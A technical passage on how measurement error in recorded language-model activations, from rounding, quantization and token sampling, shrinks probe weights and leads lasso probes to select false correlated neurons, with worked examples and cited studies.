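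Other kinds of classical error require different repeat measurements. If the probe averages activations over randomly drawn tokens, the researcher draws a second random sample of tokens from each document. If the activations come from one sampled answer and the label describes the prompt, the researcher samples a second answer to each prompt.

### Errors that repeated runs share

The method's weak point is its assumption that the errors are independent. If the errors in the two recordings each have variance σ² and their correlation is r, half the variance of the difference between the recordings is σ²(1 − r). Any error common to both recordings cancels along with X, so the neuron looks more reliable than it is.

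Khatri's measurements on Gemma 3 4B show signs of an error shared across batch sizes. The test that suggested independent rounding noise compared batch sizes only with each other, so it could not detect a shared error. A comparison with 32-bit activations can, because their rounding error is tiny. The median distance between a 32-bit and a bfloat16 recording was 0.0044 of the vector's length. If the bfloat16 errors were independent, two bfloat16 recordings should be about √2 times as far apart, or 0.0062. The actual median was lower, at 0.0049.

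Taken at face value, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the errors of two bfloat16 runs, so half the squared distance between the runs would capture only about 62 percent of the error variance. This is a rough calculation from medians on a single model, but it suggests that varying the batch size alone misses a sizeable part of the rounding error. Comparing bfloat16 recordings with 32-bit ones would capture that part. The researcher should not halve the covariance of these differences, since almost all the error is in the bfloat16 recordings.

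Some errors repeat exactly on every run, including those from low-bit weights, from feature absorption in an SAE and from keeping only the first few hundred tokens of a document. Rounding the activations can also erase the difference between texts. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found that storing activations in four bits gave some pairs of different prompts identical vectors in the deepest layers, which did not happen with eight bits. Reruns would not reveal this loss, and the reliability estimated from them would be 1.

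To measure errors like these, the researcher needs to record at least a subset of the same texts more accurately, using the full-precision model instead of the low-bit one, or the whole document instead of its opening. Regressing the original recorded values on the better ones also shows whether the error is classical, since the slope should be one if it is. No better recording exists for the features behind SAE latents, except in artificial data where the experimenter chose the features.

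### Rounding noise in three language models

Khatri made the most detailed measurement of rounding noise in probe inputs, covering Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in float32, bfloat16 and float16 precision. The study recorded the residual stream for each text at four depths, for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri then trained 768 probes, some logistic regressions and others small neural networks, to classify the sentiment of film reviews or to detect spam. Khatri trained each probe on activations recorded at one precision with a batch size of 4, then tested it on the other settings.

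In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the activations at the end of the prompt by a median of about 0.01 of their length (0.013 for Llama, 0.010 for Qwen and 0.005 for Gemma). In float16, the same change moved them about an eighth as far, as expected, since float16 has three more bits of precision. The noise grew little with layer depth.

At the prompt, only 0.076 percent of the probes' individual verdicts differed between two settings. By the 20th generated token, 2.8 percent differed, but almost all of the increase came from runs whose texts had diverged. In those runs, 12.9 percent of verdicts differed, compared with 0.15 percent where the tokens still matched. Total accuracy at the 20th token changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, because verdicts flipped in both directions about equally often.

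This is good evidence that rounding noise does not harm predictions on a fixed text, but much weaker evidence about selection. All of these probes were dense, meaning they used every coordinate of the residual stream, so independent errors in thousands of coordinates could partly cancel. A probe on ten neurons has fewer errors to average. Khatri also kept each trained probe fixed and changed its inputs, so we can't tell whether a lasso fitted to the other recording would have chosen the same coordinates. The study did not examine MLP neurons.

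Khatri measured the noise variance along the top 50 principal components of the activations, which gives a clue about the shape of the error covariance. The noise tended to be larger along components where the data varied more, with a median rank correlation of 0.88. *Measurement Error in Lasso* (Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen, 2012) shows that an error covariance exactly proportional to the covariance of the true covariates is a favourable case for selection with the naive lasso. Every neuron then has the same reliability ratio, and without a penalty every weight would shrink by the same factor.

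However, a rank correlation between data variance and noise variance measures only how well their orderings agree. Suppose the data have variance 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and the noise has variance 0.1 along the first and 0.05 along the second. The orderings agree perfectly, but the noise is 0.1 percent of the data variance along the first direction and 5 percent along the second.

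### From relative distance to reliability

It is tempting to read a relative distance of 0.01 as "1 percent noise" and a reliability of 0.99. Neither step is right.

Squaring 0.01 gives 0.0001, the squared length of the difference as a share of the squared length of the activation vector. Two independent errors contribute to that difference, so one recording's error variance, added up over all coordinates, is half of it: 0.00005 of the squared norm. (This treats the median distance as typical. With the raw data, one would average the squared distances instead, which gives more weight to the worst texts.)

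The reliability ratio compares the error with the variance across inputs, which is usually smaller than the squared norm. Activation vectors from the same layer often share a large average component, which adds to their length but does not help distinguish one text from another. The same relative distance can therefore correspond to different amounts of error relative to the variance. If the error were 0.00005 of the squared norm, it would be 0.5 percent of the variance when the variance was 1 percent of the squared norm, and 5 percent when the variance was 0.1 percent of the squared norm.

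Even the 0.5 percent is an average over the whole vector, dominated by the directions with the most variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction held between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance of the residual stream in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions.

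An error that is small relative to the total variance can be large relative to the variance outside the dominant direction. If one direction holds 99 percent of the variance, the total error is 0.5 percent, and half of that error lies outside the dominant direction, then noise makes up 0.25 of the remaining 1 percent, or a quarter of the variance that distinguishes most texts. Delisle and Tan found that SAE reconstructions of Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Leaving out the first token of each text fixes the problem in some models. In Llama 3.1 8B it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent, so Khatri's Llama vectors, which were taken at the end of the prompt, are probably unaffected. In Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7 percent.

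Single coordinates can differ just as much in reliability. For a residual-stream coordinate whose values stay near 10, bfloat16 stores only multiples of 1/16. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved a typical coordinate in Khatri's data by three or four such steps. If the difference between two recordings has a standard deviation of three steps, or 0.19, each recording has an error variance of about 0.018. The reliability is then 0.25/0.268, or 0.93, for a coordinate whose true values vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.36 for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both coordinates have nearly the same relative distance between runs, because both are close to 10.

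A published relative distance cannot replace repeated recordings, because the researcher needs the differences between recordings for each coordinate and the variance of that coordinate on the texts being studied. MLP neurons may well be recorded more reliably than the coordinate in this example, since many of them are near zero on most tokens, where floating-point values are very closely spaced, but this is an untested guess.

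### Latents and directions in quantized models

Rounding weights to a few bits causes much larger errors than changing the batch size. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured the effect of this rounding on SAE latents. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B to between four and eight bits, ran the original and rounded versions on the same tokens, and passed both sets of activations through the same SAE, which had been trained on the original model. For each latent that fired on more than one token in a thousand, Duan computed the correlation between its values under the original and rounded weights.

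| Bits per weight | Mean correlation, Pythia 70M | Latents above 0.9, Pythia 70M | Mean correlation, Gemma 2 2B | Latents above 0.9, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.97 | 99% |
| 7 | 0.96 | 86% | 0.94 | 81% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 62% | 0.89 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 38% | 0.76 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 15% | 0.49 | 12% |

The model's ability to predict text did not reliably indicate this damage. At seven bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6 percent while almost a fifth of its latents fell to a correlation of 0.9 or lower. As a check, Duan compared the original model with itself and found a correlation of exactly 1. This illustrates the earlier point about reruns, since repeating the recording on either model would have revealed none of the error.

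Under classical error, the correlation between a noisy recording W and a clean recording X is the square root of the reliability ratio, because their covariance is Var(X) and their correlation is therefore Var(X)/√(Var(X)Var(W)). Duan describes a latent with a correlation of 0.7 as "neither the original feature nor pure noise". Its reliability would be 0.7², or 0.49, so slightly more than half of its recorded variance would be noise. Duan's threshold of 0.9 for a surviving latent corresponds to a reliability of 0.81. If both recordings are equally noisy, their correlation equals the reliability itself, so a correlation of 0.7 means a reliability of 0.7.

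The squaring rule assumes classical error, and errors from low-bit weights generally aren't classical. A single latent's probe weight is multiplied by Cov(W, X)/Var(W), which equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviation of X to that of W. With a correlation of 0.7, this factor is 0.49 if the error is classical, because W then has 1.43 times the standard deviation of X. If rounding leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the factor is 0.7. If rounding lowers the standard deviation to 0.7 of the original, the factor is 1 and the weight does not shrink. Reporting both standard deviations alongside the correlation would show which case applies and would take no extra work.

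Reliability also varies too much across an SAE's latents for a single figure to describe them all. At six bits on Gemma, 92 percent of the latents in the quarter with the highest peak activations kept a reliability above 0.9, compared with 5 percent in the quarter with the lowest peaks. Duan attributes this to rounding error, which is larger than the weak signals but smaller than the strong ones. A lasso fitted to the low-bit latents would therefore choose among covariates that differ greatly in reliability.

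Some of the difference between two versions of a model may not come from rounding. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, makes this point about the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activation on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. Estimating that direction twice from different prompts gives slightly different answers, even with the same model. Showing that quantization has moved the direction therefore requires knowing how much two such estimates would differ without quantization.

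Suppose there are n prompts per class, split into two halves. Each half gives an estimated direction whose sampling variance is 4σ²/n per coordinate, where σ² is the variance of activations within a class. If the true class means are a distance δ apart in d dimensions, the expected cosine similarity between the two estimates is approximately

δ²/(δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nδ²/(dσ²)

The left-hand side has the form of a reliability ratio, signal divided by signal plus noise. Varshney calls its value the split-half floor. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 256 prompts per class, the measured floors at six depths ranged from 0.979 to 0.994, within 0.001 of the formula. Varshney applies the floor to a published cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a full-precision model and a quantized one. The earlier study did not report how many prompts it used for the estimate, so readers cannot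 tell whether 0.996 is better than chance agreement.

In Varshney's test, with 89 prompts per class, the direction from an eight-bit copy of the model had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, and the direction from a four-bit copy had a cosine of 0.9647. Directions from split halves within the four-bit copy had a cosine of 0.9803 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 over random splits. The four-bit copy's cosine with the original is more than two standard deviations below this split-half cosine, so the direction had rotated. The test detected no rotation at eight bits, but it could not have detected a drop in cosine smaller than about 0.01.

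Varshney took the baseline from within each quantized copy because low-bit weights add an error that differs from prompt to prompt. This error may make the direction harder to estimate without moving it on average. A baseline from the original model would leave out this noise, which could then look like a rotation. The eight-bit and four-bit results describe directions averaged over many prompts, so they do not give the reliability of any individual neuron.

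If someone runs the lasso on full-precision and four-bit activations and the two lists share 60 percent of their neurons, quantization may not be the cause of the difference. When Cavus and colleagues only resampled their training data, the overlap was between 45 and 69 percent.

### Averages over tokens

For many probes the largest error has nothing to do with arithmetic. A neuron's activation varies a great deal from token to token within a document, often far more than its average varies between documents. Suppose the variance within a document is 50 times the variance of the true document averages. An average over m independently drawn tokens has an error variance of 50/m, in units of the variance between documents, and a reliability of

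1/(1 + 50/m) = m/(m + 50)

With 512 tokens, the error variance is 50/512, or about 0.1, of the signal variance, and the reliability is 0.91. The reliability falls to 0.56 with 64 tokens and 0.24 with 16. A reliability of 0.95 requires 950 tokens. These figures assume that the document is much longer than the sample. If the document has only 1,024 tokens, sampling 512 without replacement halves the error variance, and using all of them removes it.

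Activations at nearby tokens are correlated, because a passage about one subject keeps the same neurons active. An average over a continuous stretch of text is therefore noisier than one over the same number of scattered tokens. Suppose the correlation between two tokens' deviations from the document average is 0.5 for neighbours and halves with each further token of distance. The error variance of the average is then (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times as large as it would be with independent tokens. The 512 tokens give the same precision as about 171 independent ones, the error variance rises to 0.29 of the signal variance, and the reliability falls to 0.77. If the correlation is 0.8 for neighbours and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each further token, the multiplier is 9 and the reliability is 0.53.

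A researcher can estimate this error without new recordings by splitting each document's tokens into two halves and averaging each half. The difference between the two averages has four times the error variance of the full average, because each half has half as many tokens and both halves contribute noise. Dividing the covariance of the differences by four therefore gives the error covariance of the full average. The researcher needs the whole vector of differences for each document, because the errors are correlated across neurons.

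The error estimate depends strongly on how the tokens are split. Putting odd-numbered tokens in one half and even-numbered tokens in the other separates neighbours whose errors are correlated, so the two averages share most of their error and the difference between them understates it. With a neighbour correlation of 0.5, this split gives an error variance of about 0.03 of the signal variance when the true value is 0.29, an underestimate by a factor of nine. Splitting the stretch into two long continuous blocks avoids nearly all of this bias, but it can overestimate the error if documents change systematically from beginning to end, since that change adds to the differences. Drawing two separate passages at random from each document is safer where the documents are long enough.

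In the examples above, sampling 512 tokens leaves an error variance of 10 to 90 percent of the signal variance, while a batch-size change in bfloat16 adds about half a percent. Rounding errors also partly cancel in an average over many tokens. The ratio of 50 is only an assumption and will vary widely between neurons, but a researcher with time for only one kind of repeat should usually draw new tokens. It is better still to change the passage, batch size and processor together in the second recording. If the sources of error are independent, their covariances add, so half the covariance of the differences between the two recordings includes them all.

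## How noise shrinks probe weights and brings in false neurons

In a probe with a single neuron, classical error multiplies the least-squares weight by the neuron's reliability ratio. Ting calculates that the weight shrinks by 1 percent when the error's standard deviation is a tenth of that of the true values, by 10 percent when it is a third, and by half when the two are equal. A more flexible model does not avoid this shrinkage. When Ting trained a small neural network with over 4,000 parameters on one noisy input, its predictions shrank towards the average by the same factor as those of a fitted straight line, whatever the strength of the L2 penalty.

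The lasso penalty shrinks the weight further. Suppose the neuron's true values have variance 1, the error has variance t, and the true weight β is positive. The recorded variance is then 1 + t, but the covariance with the label is still β. In a large sample the lasso minimises ½(1 + t)b² − βb + λ|b|, which gives

b = (β − λ)/(1 + t) if β is larger than λ, and zero otherwise

With β = 1, t = 0.25 and λ = 0.1, the weight is 0.9/1.25 = 0.72. Refitting the probe without a penalty raises the weight only to 0.8, the reliability ratio. The common practice of selecting neurons with the lasso and then refitting therefore removes the penalty's shrinkage but not the attenuation from noise.

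Noise also makes a weak neuron harder to find if the researcher rescales the recorded column to unit variance. The rescaled column's covariance with the label is β/√(1 + t), so the lasso selects the neuron only if β exceeds λ√(1 + t). At a reliability of 0.5, the smallest detectable weight is 41 percent larger than with clean data. Because λ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, detecting the same weight as with clean data takes about twice as many texts.

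### Two correlated neurons

With one neuron, noise can hide a real effect but cannot create a false one. It can create one when a second, correlated neuron is available. Suppose the true values of neurons A and B each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Their true weights are 1 and 0, so only A is relevant. Each recording has an independent error with variance 0.25, which gives both neurons a reliability ratio of 0.8.

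Write Σ_X for the covariance matrix of the true covariates (C in the irrepresentable condition) and Σ_W = Σ_X + Σ_U for that of the recorded ones. Classical error adds nothing to the covariance between the neurons and the label, which remains Σ_X β. The best unpenalised weights for the recorded values are therefore

b = Σ_W⁻¹ Σ_X β

Sørensen and colleagues proved that the naive lasso converges to these weights as the sample grows, if the number of neurons is fixed and λ shrinks to zero. For A and B, the weights solve two equations:

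1.25 b_A + 0.8 b_B = 1

0.8 b_A + 1.25 b_B = 0.8

The solution is b_A = 0.661 and b_B = 0.217. A's weight is below the 0.8 it would have in a probe by itself, and B gets a nonzero weight although its true weight is zero.

B receives this weight because its recording is a second, poorer measurement of A. B's true value correlates with A's, and the errors in the two recordings are independent, so the recordings together estimate A better than either does alone. Recorded A explains 80 percent of the variance of true A, and the two recordings together explain 83.5 percent. Including the false neuron therefore makes the probe more accurate on new texts, provided that the new recordings are equally noisy.

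Psychologists and epidemiologists call the same effect residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give an example in which hot days raise both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. In their simulation of 120 days, controlling for the recorded temperature left a correlation of −0.02 between sales and deaths. Controlling instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the ratings, 92 percent of the runs showed a significant false effect.

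### Which neuron is noisy

In the review *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026) call the matrix Σ_W⁻¹ Σ_X the reliability matrix. Its off-diagonal entries are generally not zero, so an error in one covariate can change the weights of all the others, including those measured perfectly. The table shows how the unpenalised weights of A and B depend on the errors. Its last column gives the smallest lasso penalty that keeps B out of the probe. The next part derives this penalty.

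| Errors | Weight of A | Weight of B | Penalty that excludes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | Any |
| Variance 0.25 in B only | 1 | 0 | Any |
| Variance 0.25 in A only | 0.590 | 0.328 | 0.444 |
| Variance 0.25 in each, independent | 0.661 | 0.217 | 0.444 |
| Variance 0.25 in each, correlation 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Any |
| Variance 0.25 in each, identical errors | 0.891 | −0.109 | 0.022 |

Noise in only the irrelevant neuron, B, does no harm. Noise in only the relevant neuron, A, is worse for selection than noise in both, because B is then a more accurate proxy for A. If the two errors are identical, B gets a negative weight, because subtracting some of B's recording cancels part of the error in A's.

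Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, typically between 0.3 and 0.7, and rarer when the measurements were very good or very bad. The example shows the same pattern when A and B have equal independent errors. B's weight peaks at 0.25, at a reliability of about 0.63, then declines as B becomes too noisy to be useful. But *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) calls this pattern an artefact, based on derivations that allow the two reliabilities to differ. The example is consistent with this, since B's weight rises steadily towards 0.8 if A becomes noisier while B's reliability stays the same.

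### Weights that grow, vanish or change sign

Independent errors of equal size shrink the weights on some combinations of neurons more than others. A and B usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies much more than their difference. When both combinations are scaled to have a noise variance of 0.25, the sum has a true variance of 1.8 and the difference has a true variance of 0.2. Noise therefore multiplies the weight on the sum by 1.8/2.05 = 0.878 and the weight on the difference by 0.2/0.45 = 0.444.

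The true weights, 1 and 0, have a sum of 1 and a difference of 1. Noise shrinks the sum to 0.878 and the difference to 0.444, which gives weights of (0.878 + 0.444)/2 = 0.661 and (0.878 − 0.444)/2 = 0.217, as before. Noise shrinks the difference between the weights of correlated neurons more than their sum, and a researcher needs that difference to tell which neuron is relevant.

A true weight on B changes the outcome in ways that the word "attenuation" does not suggest:

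- If B's true weight is 0.2, its estimated weight is 0.349, so the weight grows.
- If B's true weight is about −0.33, its estimated weight is zero, and the probe loses a relevant neuron.
- If B's true weight is −0.2, its estimated weight is 0.085, which has the wrong sign.

Collecting more texts does not correct the sign.

Correlation between neurons can also reduce attenuation. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), the first paper in Ting's series, reports this effect and finds that attenuation can almost disappear when there are many correlated inputs. This applies to effects that the inputs share. If A and B both had a true weight of 1, each would get 0.878, which is closer to the truth than the 0.8 for a single neuron. Many noisy copies of a signal therefore help prediction, but they do not help the lasso select the copy that matters.

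### When the false neuron enters

The probe so far has been unpenalised, and such a probe gives almost every neuron some weight anyway. For a sparse probe, the question is whether the penalty λ can keep B's weight at exactly zero.

Suppose the lasso has selected only A. As above, A's weight is (1 − λ)/(1 + t). Let ρ be the correlation between the true values of A and B. B's covariance with the label is ρ, and its covariance with A's recording is also ρ, so its covariance with the residual is

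ρ − ρ(1 − λ)/(1 + t) = ρ(t + λ)/(1 + t)

The lasso leaves B out only if this is no larger than λ. Rearranging gives the entry threshold:

B stays out if λ ≥ ρt/(1 + t − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8 and t = 0.25, the threshold is 0.2/0.45 = 0.444, or 0.398 if the researcher rescales the recorded columns to unit variance. With clean data, t and the threshold are both zero, so the lasso leaves B out at every positive penalty. The formula for unscaled columns does not include B's own error variance, so two rows of the table share the same threshold.

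A penalty of 0.444 excludes B and leaves A with a weight of 0.444, which a refit raises to 0.8. But such a large penalty can also exclude relevant neurons. Suppose the label also depends on a neuron C, which is uncorrelated with A and B and has a true weight of 0.3. The lasso selects C only if λ is below 0.3, and at any such penalty it also selects B. So no value of λ selects A and C without B, even with infinitely many texts.

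The threshold is proportional to A's true weight, β, and the lasso excludes B when λ ≥ βρt/(1 + t − ρ). A strong relevant neuron therefore tends to bring in its correlated neighbours, which can then have larger estimated weights than weaker relevant neurons.

### Errors with the same shape as the activations

The fifth row of the table has the same error variances as the fourth, and the same reliability ratio of 0.8 for each neuron, but B's weight is zero because the errors now have a correlation of 0.8, the same as the true values. The error covariance is 0.25 times Σ_X, so Σ_W is 1.25 times Σ_X, and the limit Σ_W⁻¹ Σ_X β is β/1.25. Noise shrinks the weights on the neurons' sum and difference by the same factor, so there is attenuation without false selection.

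Reliability ratios alone therefore cannot show whether noise will bring in false neurons. The correlation between the errors matters as well. If the errors of A and B have correlation r, and r is no larger than ρ, the threshold becomes

λ ≥ t(ρ − r)/(1 + t − ρ − tr)

In the example, the threshold falls from 0.444 to 0.167 when r = 0.6 and to 0.091 when r = 0.7, so errors that only roughly match the activations reduce the problem but do not remove it.

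### The conditions for correct selection

The same calculation works for any number of neurons. Let S be the set of relevant neurons, and suppose the lasso has selected exactly S with the right signs. With clean data, an irrelevant neuron j could only pick up what the penalty had left in the residual. With noisy data, it can also pick up the part of the signal that the noisy relevant neurons fail to reproduce. In a large sample its covariance with the residual is λa_j + m_j, where

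a_j = Σ_W,jS Σ_W,SS⁻¹ sgn(β_S)

m_j = (Σ_W,jS Σ_W,SS⁻¹ Σ_U,SS − Σ_U,jS) β_S

The lasso excludes neuron j only if |a_j + m_j/λ| ≤ 1. For B, a = 0.8/1.25 = 0.64 and m = 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, so the condition is 0.64 + 0.16/λ ≤ 1, which holds when λ is at least 0.444, as before.

Sørensen and colleagues turned these two terms into two conditions. The first is the irrepresentable condition applied to the recorded covariates, which requires |a_j| to be below 1 by some margin for every irrelevant neuron. The other is the measurement error condition:

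Σ_W,jS Σ_W,SS⁻¹ Σ_U,SS − Σ_U,jS = 0 for every irrelevant neuron j

This condition means that regressing an irrelevant neuron's true values on those of the relevant neurons gives the same coefficients as regressing its errors on their errors, assuming the relevant neurons' errors are not exact linear combinations of each other. The condition holds if the error covariance is proportional to Σ_X. It also holds if both the errors and the true values are uncorrelated between relevant and irrelevant neurons, which Sørensen and colleagues consider unlikely in most applications.

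Under their theorem, the naive lasso is sign consistent if both conditions hold and noise changes no relevant weight by more than that weight's own size. The theorem also requires that the number of neurons stay fixed and that λ shrink to zero more slowly than 1/√n. The limit on weight changes rules out sign reversals such as B's, where the weight moves by 0.285, from −0.2 to 0.085.

The theorem shows that the measurement error condition is sufficient. To see whether it is also necessary, Sørensen and colleagues considered noiseless labels and found that correct selection then requires |a_j + m_j/λ| ≤ 1, computed from the sample covariances. Consistent selection normally needs λ to shrink to zero, so that the lasso can eventually find relevant neurons with small weights. Wainwright, who studied clean covariates, also lets λ shrink, but more slowly than √(ln p/n). As λ shrinks, m_j/λ grows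 without limit unless m_j is zero.

Sørensen and colleagues therefore call the condition "essentially" necessary in large samples. The qualification matters because m_j can be zero by coincidence. For example, an irrelevant neuron might correlate equally with two relevant neurons that are uncorrelated with each other. If the errors are independent and equal in size and the true weights are 1 and −1, the two leftover signals cancel, so the errors don't bring in the irrelevant neuron. With weights of 1 and −0.9 the signals no longer cancel, so this exception is too fragile to rely on in real activations.

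Independent errors always break the measurement error condition if they affect every relevant neuron and an irrelevant neuron correlates with the relevant ones. Yet the same errors can make the irrepresentable condition easier to satisfy. Sørensen and colleagues show this for neurons that all have the same positive correlation ρ. With s relevant neurons, all with positive weights, unit variances and independent errors of variance t, the total in the irrepresentable condition is

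a_j = sρ/(1 + t + (s − 1)ρ)

With five relevant neurons and ρ = 0.8, this is 0.952 for clean data and 0.899 for t = 0.25. It falls because noise weakens the correlations between relevant and irrelevant neurons. But if the five true weights all equal 1, noise also raises m_j from zero to 0.225, and the penalty needed to exclude an irrelevant neuron is 2.22, five times the threshold for A and B. Checking only the irrepresentable condition on the recorded activations would therefore wrongly suggest that noise had helped.

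When the errors are more strongly correlated than the true values, even the first condition is harder to meet. For example, if ρ is 0.2, the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the errors and true values have equal variance, then the total for five relevant neurons rises from 0.56 to 0.83. Averaging over a shared sample of tokens could produce such errors.

If the neurons form groups with no correlation between groups, in either the true values or the errors, the conditions apply to each group separately, and a group without relevant neurons satisfies them automatically. Measurement error therefore brings in false neurons that correlate with relevant ones, rather than neurons chosen at random. These mistakes are hard to notice because a false neuron will usually respond to plausible texts.

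### Noise as a ridge penalty

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, describe the same effect as an added ridge penalty. If every covariate has independent noise of variance t, the expected squared-error loss on the noisy data equals the loss on the clean data plus (t/2)‖b‖². On average, the naive lasso on noisy data therefore behaves like an elastic net on clean data. The ridge penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons, so B gets some of it.

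Noise can occasionally improve selection, because an elastic net sometimes selects better than the lasso. Suppose five uncorrelated neurons are relevant, one with a true weight of 1 and four with weights of 0.2. An irrelevant neuron has a correlation of −0.4 with the strong one and 0.4 with each of the weak ones. With clean data, its total in the irrepresentable condition is 4 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.2, so the lasso selects it. At λ = 0.1, independent errors of variance 0.25 change a_j + m_j/λ to 0.8, so the lasso drops the false neuron but keeps the weak relevant ones. The strong neuron's leftover signal has the opposite sign to the penalty's effect and cancels part of it.

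Nouraie and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation with 1,000 covariates and 100 observations, in which the irrepresentable condition failed. They fitted the lasso to random halves of the data. Without noise, it selected ten false covariates 47 percent of the time on average, nearly as often as the four weak relevant ones (56 percent). After they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, it selected the false covariates only 9 percent of the time. With even more noise, it eventually stopped selecting the relevant covariates too.

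Accidental noise is still not a remedy, because the repair depends on particular signs and weights and can fail at another penalty. In the example with five relevant neurons, lowering λ to 0.005 changes the total to −2.24, so the false neuron returns with a negative weight. Nouraie and colleagues give a case with correlated relevant covariates in which any amount of independent noise makes a violation worse.

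### How much noise is too much

The entry threshold shows when noise is large enough to matter. The penalty needed to exclude chance correlations, about σ√(2 ln p/n), is 0.043 with 10,000 neurons, 10,000 texts and a response noise σ of 1. Solving the threshold for t gives the largest error variance at which B stays out:

t = λ(1 − ρ)/(ρ − λ)

At a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 0.043 × 0.2/0.757 = 0.011. An error variance just over 1 percent of the true variance is enough to bring in the false neuron, even though that much error shrinks A's weight in a single-neuron probe by only about 1 percent. The table gives the limit for other correlations and sample sizes, all with 10,000 neurons, independent errors and a true weight of 1 for A.

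| Texts | Penalty | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.136 | 19% | 4.1% | 0.83% |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 4.7% | 1.1% | 0.24% |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 1.4% | 0.35% | 0.07% |

With more data, less noise is enough to bring in a false neuron. The penalty only has to exclude chance correlations, which shrink as the sample grows, so a researcher with more texts can use a smaller λ to find weaker neurons. But B's covariance with the leftover signal does not shrink, because it is not due to chance. Once λ falls below the threshold, the lasso selects B as it would a weak but real predictor. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the false positive rate in ordinary regression also rises with sample size, approaching 100 percent in some cases.

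The limits are not sharp in a finite sample. With 10,000 texts and a correlation of 0.8, B would enter by chance in roughly 8 percent of samples even with exact recordings. It enters about half the time at an error variance of 1.1 percent, and about 94 percent of the time at 2.5 percent.

With σ = 1, a neuron with a true weight of 1 explains half of the variance in the label, which is unusually high. If A's true weight is 0.2 instead, the limit at 10,000 texts and a correlation of 0.8 rises from 1.1 to 7.3 percent, because A leaves less signal in the residual for B to pick up. A probe is therefore less sensitive to noise in any one neuron when many neurons each carry a weak signal of the property. However, the leftover signals of several relevant neurons can add up, as they do when the correlations are equal.

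Researchers often use penalties below 0.043. *Sparse Matrix Inversion with Scaled Lasso* (2012) calls √(2 ln p/n) the universal penalty level and warns that cross-validation, which tunes λ for accurate prediction, may give a penalty smaller than σ times this level. *Scaled Sparse Linear Regression* (2011) describes the slightly larger penalties used in its own theory as somewhat conservative. Noisy covariates are another reason to expect cross-validation to give too small a penalty for selection, because including B improves predictions from the recorded values.

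The same arithmetic helps to explain why Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2008), in *Sparse recovery under matrix uncertainty*, describe the lasso as "extremely unstable" in recovering the set of relevant covariates, "even if the noise level is very small". They add that its predictions are typically satisfactory when the noise is small. With an error variance of 2 percent, a correlation of 0.8 and λ = 0.043, A gets a weight of 0.93 and B a weight of 0.016. The predictions and a ranking by weight are almost unaffected, but the list of selected neurons wrongly includes B. Dropping all weights below 0.05 would remove B, but also any relevant neuron with an equally small estimate.

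### Rounding noise in bfloat16

Batch-size noise in bfloat16 is close to these limits. The previous section converted Khatri's distances between runs into error variances. Their size relative to the true variance depends on how much the activations vary across texts compared with their squared length. If the variance across texts is 1 percent of the squared length, the error variance at the end of the prompt is about 0.8 percent of the true variance for Llama, 0.5 percent for Qwen and 0.1 percent for Gemma. At a correlation of 0.8, all three are below the 1.1 percent limit for 10,000 texts, but Llama and Qwen are above the 0.35 percent limit for 100,000. If the variance across texts is only 0.1 percent of the squared length, the error variances are ten times as large relative to the true variance, and all three models exceed the limit for 10,000 texts.

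These are averages over all coordinates, and the limits assume a strong relevant neuron and independent errors. They therefore do not show that bfloat16 noise ruins sparse probes in general.

Recording in float16 is an easy way to reduce batch-size noise in models that do not overflow. The noise is about an eighth as large in float16, so the error variance is about 64 times smaller. For Llama and Qwen, the error variance would be roughly 0.01 percent of the true variance in the first case above and 0.1 percent in the second. Both are below the limit for 100,000 texts at a correlation of 0.8.

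Khatri found more rounding noise along the principal components where the data vary more, but this does not establish that the noise has the harmless shape. Noise can match this ranking and still be almost as harmful as independent errors. For A and B, the principal components are the sum and the difference, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Proportional noise with the same total variance as in the example would have variances of 0.45 and 0.05 along them. Noise with variances of 0.26 and 0.24 ranks the components in the same order, yet it gives B a weight of 0.210, compared with 0.217 for independent errors.

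Khatri also measured only the 50 highest-variance components out of thousands. To tell two highly correlated neurons apart, a probe relies on the difference between them, which varies little and probably lies mostly outside those 50 components.

Rounding also gives some reason to doubt proportionality. Larger activations have larger rounding errors, which can make reliability ratios similar across neurons but does not make the errors of two neurons correlate. The final step rounds each coordinate separately, so its errors should be nearly independent. But errors from earlier layers pass through the network's weight matrices and could acquire correlations like those of the activations. How much of the total error comes from each source is unknown and can't be determined from Khatri's published figures.

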